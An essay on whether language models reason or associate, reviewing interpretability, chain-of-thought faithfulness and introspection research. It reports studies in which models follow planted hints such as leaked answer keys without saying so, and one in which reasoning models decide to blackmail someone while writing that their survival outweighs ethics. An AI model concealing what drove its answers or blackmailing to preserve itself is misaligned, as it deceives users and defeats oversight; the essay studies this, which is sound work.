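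Developers can also *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further for a more specific purpose. In a common version, people score the model's responses and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that later responses score higher. A model that has learned from internet forums to reply "that's a stupid question" will stop doing so after enough low scores. Gottlieb and colleagues compare this to counterconditioning, with the low score in place of the shock. They do not assume that the model feels anything, because on their account a negative value only has to discourage the behaviour.

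Users can also change settings such as *temperature*, which controls how often the model outputs something other than the most likely token. At a high temperature, a model that always answered "France" when asked where Paris is will vary its wording. Gottlieb and colleagues deny that changing the temperature acts directly on the transition from Paris to France. It is more like attaching electrodes to someone's brain so that she thinks of food whenever she does sums. We would learn nothing from this about how she did sums before.

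These comparisons are reasonable, but the first two provide little evidence by themselves. Everything a model can do depends on its weights, so even a rule of inference would have come from training, and more training could remove it. That training changes a model's transitions is therefore no evidence that they are associative. It matters whether *only* training changes them, which we can test with the fourth way of influencing a model, talking to it.

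### Why conversation is the hard case

Suppose a chatbot says that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, and a user points out that Baltimore is not in Texas. If the chatbot then changes its answer, it appears to have responded to a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this is the best evidence against their view. They also discuss *in-context learning*. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and asks what goes with 4, a model can answer 9, apparently by finding the rule "double it and add one". They grant that this looks like real learning and not much like associative learning.

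Gottlieb and colleagues reply that it is a stretch to say conversation changes the model, since it leaves the weights unchanged. Their main argument is that a conversation influences a model rationally only if what the user says becomes the reason on which the model acts. A reason *for* doing something need not be the reason someone does it. Rain is a reason to take an umbrella, but a man may take his because it matches his outfit. Philosophers disagree about whether the reasons people act on are beliefs, propositions or facts, but on all these views, something can be a person's reason only if she believes it or has some stronger relation to it, such as knowing it. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are plausibly in its weights. Since conversation does not change the weights, they conclude that the model can't come to believe what the user tells it, and so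 the remark can't become its reason.

They also consider a less demanding answer, that a remark influences a model rationally by directing its attention. They doubt that a transformer's "attention" is attention in the ordinary sense. Their further objection draws on Siegel's view that we can assess attention as rational or irrational only when the conclusion of an inference controls it, as when an employer infers something from a prejudice and then looks only at certain parts of a CV. To find out whether a model's attention is of this type, we would first have to know whether the model infers.

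This argument has a gap even if Gottlieb and colleagues are right that conversation is not rational influence. They concede that conversation doesn't seem to be extinction or counterconditioning either. If it still changes what a model does next, then these are not the only ways to change the model's transitions. They therefore need to say that conversation doesn't change the transitions at all, and their reason is again that the weights stay the same.

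### Thoughts that last only as long as a conversation

There seems to be no published reply to Gottlieb and colleagues yet. The two objections below, which are not taken from the literature, both question whether a premise has to be stored in the weights.

When the woman in the rain first looks out of the window, she judges that it is raining. She can infer from this judgement at once, whether or not it becomes a lasting belief. The detective who supposes that the butler is guilty reasons from something she may never believe. Gottlieb and colleagues allow for such passing thoughts, because they define "thoughts" to include judgements made at a particular moment as well as standing beliefs. But when they discuss conversation, they consider only beliefs, which they place in the weights because beliefs are standing states. That reason does not apply to passing judgements. If a model makes judgements,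 the natural place to look for them is its temporary activity, which changes with every remark in a conversation.

A state that leaves nothing behind can still be a judgement, it seems, which counts against the view that to judge something is to start believing it. A woman with severe amnesia, for example, might be able to follow a conversation but forget it as soon as it ends. She hears a noise on the roof and says that the streets must be wet. When her nurse tells her that the noise is only a garden hose, she says that they may be dry. An hour later she hears the noise again and says that the streets must be wet. She had changed her mind for a good reason, although she then forgot the reason and the nurse's remark had no lasting effect on how she moves from one thought to another.

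Gottlieb and colleagues could point out that her brain may store the remark for a few minutes by briefly changing the connections between its cells, whereas a model's weights don't change even briefly. But this difference doesn't seem to determine whether she reasoned. If we discovered that her brain held the remark only as a pattern of activity, we would still say she reasoned from it. It also doesn't seem to matter that a chatbot relies on the stored text of the conversation, since a woman who had to keep checking a note would still be reasoning from what it said.

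If these objections are right, a model's fixed weights do not prevent it from inferring during a conversation, but it might still only associate. The user's remark about Baltimore might work by association, if the words "not in Texas" simply make "Baltimore" a less likely continuation. The model's reply is compatible with both inference and association.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model assigned "Austin" a 98% probability of being the next word. It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in its training data.

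A model's neurons are hard to interpret because each one tends to do several unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore built a copy of the model in which 30 million *features* replaced many of the neurons. A feature is active only on certain kinds of text, and often corresponds to something recognisable, such as Texas. The researchers then traced which features affected which others on the way to the answer. "Dallas" activated a group of features for Texas, and "capital" activated a group that promotes naming a capital. Together these groups promoted "Austin". A direct link also ran from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to have used both the two-step route and a shortcut.

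Because the copy is imperfect, the researchers tested this explanation on the original model. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the model's most likely answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), so it still named state capitals, but the wrong ones. They then gave the model similar prompts about other cities, found the features for the states or countries containing those cities, and substituted them for the Texas features while the model completed the sentence about Dallas.

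| **City in the other prompt** | **What replaced Texas** | **Most likely answer** | **Probability** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | Constantinople | 93% |

The last three replacements worked only when the researchers activated the new features much more strongly, perhaps because the sentence refers to the capital of a *state*.

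Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) concludes that the model combines independent facts instead of repeating a memorised response. That conclusion is fair for this sentence, as long as we remember the shortcut. Generalising from it would be rash, because *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and even then revealed only a small part of what the model was doing.

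Similar experiments on other systems make the result less likely to be a fluke. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text on two-step questions. The models had to get from a flag to the country's capital, then from the capital to a fact about it. In 40 such cases, replacing the country alone could redirect the final answer.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined a model that works through intermediate steps in its internal activity before it answers. The researchers took pairs of problems that ended with the same input but had different intermediate results, and copied the internal activity from one problem into the other. When they did this at the start, the model gave the answer to the problem the activity came from in 90.1% of cases. When they did it at the fifth of the six internal steps, the figure was only 0.5%. Anyone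 who intervened only at the later steps would have wrongly concluded that the intermediate result made no difference.

### What replacing a premise can show

In the coffee case, it doesn't matter whom the man sees. If Aline's sister had startled him just as much, he would still have spilled his coffee and concluded that his shirt was stained. In the Dallas case, replacing Texas with another state changes the answer to one that fits the new state. So the model's representation of Texas contributes to the answer through its content, as a premise does, and not merely as a cause.

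A measure of causal influence alone could not have shown this. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes one. The researchers run a model normally and note the probability it gives the correct answer. They run it again with random noise added to the subject of the question. Finally, they repeat the normal run but replace the activity at one position *i* and one layer *l* with the activity from the noisy run. The effect of that activity is

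IE(*i*, *l*) = P(normal run) − P(run with the replacement)

where P is the probability of the correct answer. If the replacement lowers this probability from 0.98 to 0.10, the effect is 0.88. A high score shows that the activity mattered, but not why. In the coffee case, the man's hand would also get a high score.

Replacing Texas with California gives us more evidence, but it does not rule out association. Someone who had memorized the state capitals as pairs would think of "Sacramento" when she thought of California and capitals together, and of "Atlanta" when she thought of Georgia instead. Her answers would change just as the model's did. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* quotes Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at the company, who says that the structures Anthropic found "look a lot like associative memory".

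The two accounts of the Dallas experiment also differ on an important detail. Anthropic's summary for general readers describes features representing "Dallas is in Texas". According to the technical paper, the features represent various things related to Texas and together stand for Texas in general. The general concept of Texas is neither true nor false, so it is not a premise. Having Texas come to mind at the mention of Dallas is different from thinking that Dallas is in Texas, as Siegel's example of the woman who notices the dark and remembers the lightbulbs shows.

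The features that the researchers moved between prompts could also have carried some of the answer, such as "Sacramento" in the features for California, because every prompt that supplied replacement features asked for a capital. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes a way to avoid this by taking the replacement from a prompt that asks a different question. One of its prompts pairs EPFL, a Swiss university, with 41, the telephone code for Switzerland. Researchers could put the intermediate step from this prompt into a question about capitals. Getting "Bern" would show that they had moved the country, while getting "41" would show that they had moved the answer.

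None of these experiments tested for a taking. To do that, researchers would have to find something in the model that represents the premises as supporting the conclusion, then suppress it while leaving the premises alone. If the model still reached the conclusion, the taking would be idle, like the support Carl sees in the job record. The features that promote naming a capital are not a taking, because they help determine what kind of answer the model gives but don't represent anything as a reason for it.

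### Sentence-like structure

Bare inferential transitions need sentence-like states. In a sentence, the order and role of the parts matter, so "the dog bit the man" differs from "the man bit the dog". A system that represents only dog, man and biting could not distinguish the two. It must also track what fills each role, which researchers call *variable binding*.

Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that transformers do badly here. Gröndahl and colleagues found that transformers do not use variable binding. McCoy and colleagues found that they have only a limited ability to build complex meanings from parts and recombine those parts systematically. The philosopher Colin Klein argues that models can represent structure without having structured representations, much as the phrase "a long list" represents something long without being long. The experimental findings date from 2024 or earlier,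 and newer models may do better, but better performance would not answer Klein's argument, which concerns the architecture.

On the other side, Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, hold that transformers combine features of neural networks and symbol-manipulating systems. They note that the higher layers handle syntax and track which earlier words a pronoun refers to. But they doubt that models build the meaning of an expression strictly from the meanings of its parts. The paper is also about what gives a model's words meaning, not how the model reaches conclusions.

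Anthropic found that Claude uses many of the same features for a concept whether the text is in English, French or Chinese, and suggests that Claude has "a kind of universal 'language of thought.'" Philosophers usually use this phrase for a language that has sentences with a grammar, whereas Anthropic's finding is that concepts are shared between languages. The finding still counts against Stoljar and Zhang's claim that a model's premises are only about English words.

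Another experiment from the same research is more relevant to structure. The education company DeepLearning.AI reports in *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* that the model completed "the opposite of small is" with "large", but answered "little" when the researchers replaced its representation of antonyms with one of synonyms. The model therefore seems to represent the operation separately from the word it applies it to, much as a rule can apply to different contents. But this doesn't establish that it uses a rule, because a mind could have learned one association from smallness and oppositeness to "large", and another from smallness and sameness to "little".

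Failures do not settle the matter either. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) studied a model trained on two-step questions. The researchers could read off the item that links the two steps by the fifth layer. But the title implies that a model may know the facts for both steps and still fail to combine them. Such a failure could mean that the model has no general rule for combining facts, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow for frequent breakdowns, so a model that often fails could still have the rule.

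Finding sentence-like states in a model would not be enough to show that it infers, as Gottlieb and colleagues point out, because one sentence-like thought can bring another to mind by association, whatever its structure. Researchers could test whether the structure matters by keeping the structure of a problem and replacing everything in it with invented items, so that no association learned in training could supply the answer. In-context learning already resembles this test somewhat, since the pairs of numbers in a prompt may be new to the model.

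For Buckner, inference is a refined form of association, so a purely associative mind might still infer. This changes what Gottlieb and colleagues' conclusion would mean. They accept that the line between inference and association may be blurred, but say this makes no difference if extinction and counterconditioning are the only ways of directly changing a model. Whether those are the only ways depends on what conversation does.

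The table applies the three theories to the evidence from inside models and from conversation.

| **Theory** | **What it requires for inference** | **What the evidence supports** | **What remains open** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boghossian's taking view | The reasoner takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws it because of that. | Some answers depend on what an intermediate step represents. | Whether anything in the model represents support, and whether it helps produce the answer. Boghossian also denies that machines are responsible for their reasoning. |
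| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's bare transitions | A built-in rule leads from one sentence-like state to another because of their structure. | The model can apply one operation to different contents. | Whether the states are sentence-like, and whether a rule or a set of learned associations connects them. |
| Buckner's similarity view | The reasoner flexibly judges that the present case is like others. | The route that leads to Austin also works for other states and countries, and conversation can change answers without retraining. | Whether the model gets its answers by judging similarity, and how flexible it must be for this to count as inference. |

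## Whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence about Dallas, it wrote "Austin" without mentioning Texas, and researchers had to search its internal activity for the missing step. Many models now write such steps down. A *chain of thought* is the text a model writes as working before it answers, and developers train *reasoning models* to write long ones. If a model writes that Dallas is in Texas, that the capital of Texas is Austin, and that the answer is therefore Austin, it seems, unlike the woman in the rain, to have stated its premises and then concluded from them.

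This looks like the best case for anyone who thinks that a reasoner must articulate her premises, a requirement that some readers attribute to Audi although he rejects it. But there are three conditions that a chain of thought might meet:

- The text states the premises before the conclusion.
- The answer depends on those premises.
- The reasoner consciously holds them.

A student who looks up an answer in the back of the book and then copies a proof above it meets the first condition but not the second. In the Dallas case, the answer depended on a step that the model never wrote. As for the third condition, someone working through a long calculation on paper doesn't need to keep the earlier lines in mind, and nobody has shown whether a language model has anything consciously in mind. The experiments provide evidence only about the first two conditions.

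A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can affect its answer because the model computes the answer from all the text so far. But that text includes the question, so the model can also get from the question to the answer without using the reasoning. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it describes the factors that produced the answer.

### One argument, two ways of reaching the answer

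In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked a model what percentage of an invented population owns at least four televisions if 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, or 7.2%, and chose the matching option, D.

Two models could both write exactly this when given a copy of the question in which a stray line marks D as correct. One might ignore the line and favour no option until it has multiplied the two numbers. The other might settle on D as soon as it reads the line, and write out the multiplication only because answers to such questions usually include one. The argument is correct in both cases, and a reader could not tell which model wrote it. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the general point that a consistent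 chain of reasoning does not show whether a model reasoned step by step or made up an explanation afterwards.

An experimenter could distinguish the two models by changing something and asking again.

| **Change** | **The answer depends on the working** | **The answer was fixed beforehand** |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the working and ask for an answer at once | The model may choose another option | D |
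| Change 24% to 20% in the working and let the model continue | The working now leads to 6%, so the model abandons D | D |
| Delete the stray line and start again | D | The model may choose another option |

Lanham and colleagues made the second change. Their model carried on from the false figure to 6%, found that this was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. (It should have stayed with 7.2%, which is slightly closer to 6%.)

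Suppose a third model multiplies the numbers internally before it writes anything, and then writes the multiplication out. Editing the text would not change the model's answer, yet the text would accurately describe how the model reached it. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful. So if an edit doesn't change the answer, the text may have played no part in producing it, but this doesn't show that the text is false.

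### Planting a hint

The third row of the table describes a *hint test*. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples that were biased towards a particular answer. The models tended to give that answer and offer other reasons for it, without mentioning the bias.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the current form of the test, which has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
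2. Ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is the proportion of cases kept at step 3 that pass step 4. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on two reasoning models, using six types of hint. Young reports disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint. The models learned to do this but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

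Young used the same six types of hint on twelve reasoning models whose weights are public. Across 498 questions, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another language model classified the written reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and did not rise consistently with model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that it was higher because his hints were more explicit, his criteria were broader, and the model was perhaps a later version.

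He also classified the cases a second way, counting certain key phrases as acknowledgement and having a panel of three models judge the remaining cases.

| **Hint** | **Single judge** | **Key phrases, then panel** |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data field in the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
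| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The figures for the professor differ so much because the methods measured different things. The key-phrase method counted any mention of the professor, whereas the judge assessed whether the reasoning *relied* on the hint. Many of the models therefore seem to have mentioned the professor's opinion without presenting it as their reason. For example, a text might name the opinion that influenced the answer but not use it as a premise, because it sets the opinion aside and argues for the same answer on other grounds.

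The sixth hint put the wrong answer first in the list of options. It rarely worked, and Young left it out of the comparison. Like the position of the stockings, the order of the options is not something anyone would reason from, but an expert's opinion or an answer key is a good premise. When a model follows one of these hints without mentioning it, the hint test does not distinguish whether the model made an inference from a premise it left out or the hint merely made one answer more likely.

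The final reply that users see is usually less informative than the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final replies. Young describes this as suppression, though a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

### Deleting and editing the working

Lanham and colleagues introduced several of the tests that intervene on the written steps. They cut the working short, planted mistakes in it, reworded it and replaced it with rows of dots. Cutting it short changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. The dots did not improve accuracy, so the working did not help just by giving the model more time to compute. Rewording made little difference either, which suggests that the model was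 not hiding information in its choice of words. On most tasks, the largest model relied on its working less than a smaller one did, perhaps because it could answer without it.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, develop the test with planted mistakes. They take a problem that a model has answered correctly in several steps, alter one step, delete everything after it, and make the model continue. The model may then carry on as if the mistake were not there, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B, a small model, followed the mistake to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems.

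When Jia and Mu altered only numbers, the planted mistakes were still sixteen times as likely to lead to a wrong answer on difficult arithmetic as on school problems. The pattern therefore does not seem to be due only to the kinds of mistake used, which had mostly differed between the mathematics problems and the others. The classification is less certain for the hardest set, where human checkers decided that the model had in fact ignored the mistake in 40% of one group of cases.

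These percentages probably understate how much the written reasoning matters. A model that writes "wait, the problem says 24%, not 20%" has clearly used the altered line, though not as a premise. A model that silently ignores a mistake may have worked out the answer again from the question, just as the woman in the rain could fall back on what her neighbour told her.

An artificial edit may also leave a model's answer unchanged only because the new sentence is out of place. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that inserting handwritten sentences or sentences from another model into a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects on its decisions. Sentences that the model itself might have written at that point had much larger effects.

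To avoid this problem, Macar and colleagues had a model rewrite its reasoning many times from a chosen sentence onwards, and compared the outcomes when the content of that sentence never reappeared. They applied the method to a scenario in which reasoning models sometimes decide to blackmail someone. The models often wrote that their own survival took precedence over ethics, which looks like a premise for the blackmail. But removing such sentences had almost no effect on the decision, and removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger one. The remark about survival seems to have been like Carl's rule about people who change jobs, a reason he could state but that did not influence him.

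Even when an edit changes the answer, the model might only be reacting to text that no longer makes sense. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, dealt with this by predicting the new answer in advance. They gave models chains of invented facts, each relating one made-up thing to another, and had them write down every step. They then left the written words alone and replaced the internal activity at one step, as in the Dallas experiment, to see whether the model would give the answer that followed from the new step.

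For Qwen3-4B, this happened in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the researchers put the same activity at a random position. This is good evidence that the content of the written steps contributed to the answer. Editing the words themselves gave a higher figure, 88.2%, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that such editing exaggerates faithfulness. They may be right, but their own figure may be too low, because the original word was still there when they replaced the activity, and the model's earliest layers could have passed it on. A smaller model's rate was 54.8% overall, falling from 68% on two-step chains to 30% on six-step chains. So harder problems don't always make a model rely more on its written steps, and a weak model may write steps that it then fails to use.

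Depending on a step is also different from being supported by it. A model might rely on an irrelevant remark in its working, as the depressive moves from fun to suffering, or fail to rely on a line that proves the answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) therefore measures separately which earlier steps a model's answer depends on and which are enough to justify it. If the model inferred its answer from good premises, the answer would depend on the steps that justify it. But a bad inference and an association would both make the answer depend on steps that don't justify it, so these measurements can't settle whether a model infers.

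### How early the answer is settled

Researchers may be able to detect when a model's answer is already fixed while it is still writing its reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at each stage of their reasoning. They used three methods: training a small program to read the model's internal activity, interrupting the model to make it answer at once, and giving the text so far to another language model.

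On questions that mostly tested recall, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and internal activity became informative at about the same rate, which suggests that it was working out the answer as it wrote. The contrast was weaker in GPT-OSS.

An answer that someone can predict early may still change. A doctor may suspect measles at first sight and change her mind after the blood test. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, come closer to showing that later steps don't affect the answer. They cut off the working after each sentence and recorded the model's confidence in its answer. They kept only cases in which the working had made a difference, so their results don't show how often it does. In these cases, confidence typically jumped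 at a single sentence and then hardly changed, although the models went on writing as if they were checking and reconsidering. The jump came after 13–23% of the working for one model and after 43–68% for another.

They then altered 20% of the numbers either before or after the jump, using one of the models and a set of competition problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the jump, and in 95% when they came after it. This comparison somewhat favours their conclusion, because when they altered the earlier numbers they also deleted the rest of the working, where the model might have corrected the errors. The later steps also had some effect, since altering half of the numbers in them changed 28% of the answers. Some of these steps may have been real checks, which leave confidence unchanged when they find no error but could have changed the answer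 if they had found one.

Some decisions seem to precede the working. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before it has written anything can sometimes be used to predict whether it will decide to use an external tool. When the researchers pushed this activity in the opposite direction, the decision changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the task. The working then often justified the new decision instead of resisting it, much as people justified whatever answer Evans and Wason gave them. This is close to the second model in the television example, except that here the experimenters fixed the answer.

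### Influences that work through the written steps

The main reply to the hint tests is that an influence can act through the written reasoning without being mentioned in it. Suppose a professor's opinion makes a model look for evidence in favour of option B, and the evidence it writes down then leads it to choose B. The written reasoning helped to produce the answer even though it omits the professor's opinion. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, call such reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful.

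To test this, they separate two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let *q* be the question and *w* the working that the model writes for it. Let *q*ₕ be the question with the hint and *w*ₕ the working that the model writes for that. P(*q*, *w*) is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading *q* and *w*. Then, averaging over many questions:

direct effect = P(*q*ₕ, *w*) − P(*q*, *w*)

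indirect effect = P(*q*, *w*ₕ) − P(*q*, *w*)

Suppose that without a hint, the model gives the hinted answer with a probability of 0.05. If adding the hint but keeping the reasoning written without it raises the probability to 0.25, the direct effect is 0.20. If removing the hint but keeping the reasoning written with it gives a probability of 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.40, and most of the hint's influence came through the written reasoning.

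Zaman and Srivastava applied this to written reasoning that did not mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, they found an indirect effect for all three small models in their main experiment, on every set of questions. When the hint was the answer in a data field, the direct effect was generally larger, as one would expect if the models took the answer from the field and justified it afterwards. The results for larger models were mixed.

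They also sampled many pieces of working for the same question. For one model, the chance that at least one of sixteen mentioned the professor was close to 90%. The model could therefore mention the hint, but this is weak evidence about any single piece of working that didn't. Only 36% of the mentions reported by their detection program were real, and it missed 69% of the actual mentions. They repeated some of their other tests on working that contained none of the hint's words, and got the same results.

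An indirect effect might also be trivial, because a model that reads "so the answer is B" at the end of the working may simply repeat the B. Macar and colleagues address this worry with 40 problems on which a professor's opinion, given as a hint, had influenced a model. For each problem, they took one piece of working that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They added its first sentence to a copy of the question without the hint, then its first two sentences, and so on, and had the model finish each version 100 times. The hinted answer gradually became more common as they added sentences, and usually no single sentence was responsible for the increase. The models also wrote "Wait", which often precedes a change of direction, 30% less often when the hint was present.

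*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) shows that the two types of test can disagree badly. A standard score, based on how much deleting the written reasoning changes the answer, tended to rate the reasoning as more faithful when an unmentioned hint had changed the answer than when the model had solved the problem unaided. This happened because the unaided answers came from problems the model could solve without written reasoning, so deleting it made little difference. A high score showed that the answer depended on the text, but not that the text included everything that influenced the answer.

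How much an omission matters depends partly on how the text is used. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret models, and argues against assuming that they are one. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) compares the text to a scratchpad that a model uses for hard tasks, which can be revealing without recording every step. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of DiffusionGemma, which composes text in blocks, was about as useful for monitoring as that of the ordinary Gemma model.

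Another experiment by Macar and colleagues is the most instructive on the question of inference. They had a model decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job, and changed only the name on each CV to suggest a different sex or ethnicity. Models almost never mention an applicant's sex or ethnicity in their written reasoning. But the name affected which considerations the model wrote down, such as whether the applicant was overqualified, and those considerations affected the decision. This resembles the version of Carl's case in which the surname only makes him quicker to hold the job changes against the applicant, and he still infers his conclusion from those changes.

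People also leave out influences, as the shoppers did with the position of the stockings, and nobody concludes that the reasons people give never affect their choices. An omission is therefore not enough to dismiss a model's chain of thought, but some omissions are serious. If a model chose B because the answer key listed B, then its premise, if it had one, was the key's answer, and three paragraphs of biology in favour of B leave out the only argument that affected its choice.

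## Whether language models can report what produced their answers

A model may choose option B because the question includes an answer key, yet leave the key out of its written reasoning. If asked afterwards whether the key affected its choice, it might correctly say yes, but that answer might not come from introspection. The model may have reread the question, seen the key and guessed that it mattered, as any other reader could. It may also have learned from its training text that people who have an answer key tend to use it.

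Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, lists four conditions that a model's report about itself must meet to count as introspective:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- This dependence is internal. The model does not work out its state by reading what it has already written.
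- The model represents the state as a state of its own before describing it.

A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it probably learned to say so in training and would say so whatever was going on inside it. Lindsey's condition that the model must represent the state rules out a different case. Researchers might stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about", as answers to that question usually do, and then write "love" because of the stimulation. The report is true and depends on the state, but the model produced it without recognising the state. Lindsey admits that his experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this condition. He also leaves open whether models have experiences, so saying that a model "notices" a state means only that its reports respond to the state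 in the right way.

Even a report that meets all four conditions may leave out what produced an answer. While reading the job application, Carl might notice that something is affecting him and might name it as dislike. But to learn that he did not infer his conclusion from the job record, he would also have to know that the dislike produced the conclusion. Noticing a state, naming it and knowing that it caused an answer are separate abilities, and most experiments on language models test only noticing or naming.

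### Explaining a sum

In one well-known failure, a language model misreported what had produced its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers by parallel routes, one estimating the size of the sum and another working out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens.

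Haiku had presumably learned to explain sums from many written explanations, and it produced a similar one. Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their choices in much the same way. If Haiku had used the schoolbook method, it would probably have given the same explanation. The explanation would then have been accurate, but it still would not have depended on how Haiku did the sum.

The model may have only misunderstood the request. "How did you get that?" often means "show me that it's right", and the schoolbook method does show that. In Siegel's terms, the model may have given a defensive reason when the researchers wanted an explanatory one. But we have no sign that it could have given an explanatory one. This is a single case, however, and a model could still have access to other states even if it has no more access to how it adds than a person has to early vision.

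### Whether a model knows more about itself than another model does

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) apply a standard like Nisbett and Wilson's to language models. A model must predict its own replies more accurately than a second model can. The researchers show the first model a prompt, such as the start of a number sequence, and ask about the reply it would give, for example whether its next number would be odd or even. The model must answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

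In one comparison, researchers trained Llama 70B on examples of its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions about itself changed to match. They conclude that models have privileged access to some facts about themselves.

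This access is narrow. Before the special training, models predicted their own behavior about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. But models still struggled to predict features of long outputs such as stories, and training did not improve their performance on related tests of self-knowledge.

Binder and colleagues also suggest that a model could succeed simply by working out its reply internally and then checking whether the number is even. A person could do the same, and she would learn what she was going to conclude but not which of her beliefs would lead her there. So the experiment doesn't test whether a model knows the causes of its answers, or whether it can notice a state it is already in.

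Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Llama may predict itself better than GPT-4o predicts it simply because the two models are very different. They therefore compared 21 open models, including nearly identical ones, such as models whose training differed only in its initial random numbers.

Their main experiment concerned grammar. Given two similar sentences, S₁ and S₂, they measured which one a model was more likely to write by calculating

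log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability the model assigns to a sentence. A positive result means that the model prefers S₁. They also asked the model directly which sentence was better English. If it can introspect, its answers should match its own preferences more closely than they match those of a near-copy.

Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The models generally did well at grammar on both measures, but the measures agreed only weakly, and a model's answers matched a near-copy's preferences about as well as they matched its own. A second experiment, on predicting words, also gave no evidence of introspection.

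A model could fail this test and still have access to its own states. If identical twins always had toothache at the same time, one twin's complaints would predict her sister's toothache as well as her own, though she feels only her own. The weak agreement between what models answer and what they would write is therefore stronger evidence against such access. It suggests that a model's answers about grammar draw on something other than the preferences that guide its writing.

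### Placing a concept in a model

An experimenter can't tell from these comparisons which state a model is in when it reports. Lindsey avoids this problem by putting a known state into the model. To find the pattern of activity for "bread", he records the model's activity just before it answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts its average activity for the same request about other words. He can then add this pattern to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation. If *h* is the model's activity at some layer and *v* is the pattern for bread, the model continues from *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the added pattern.

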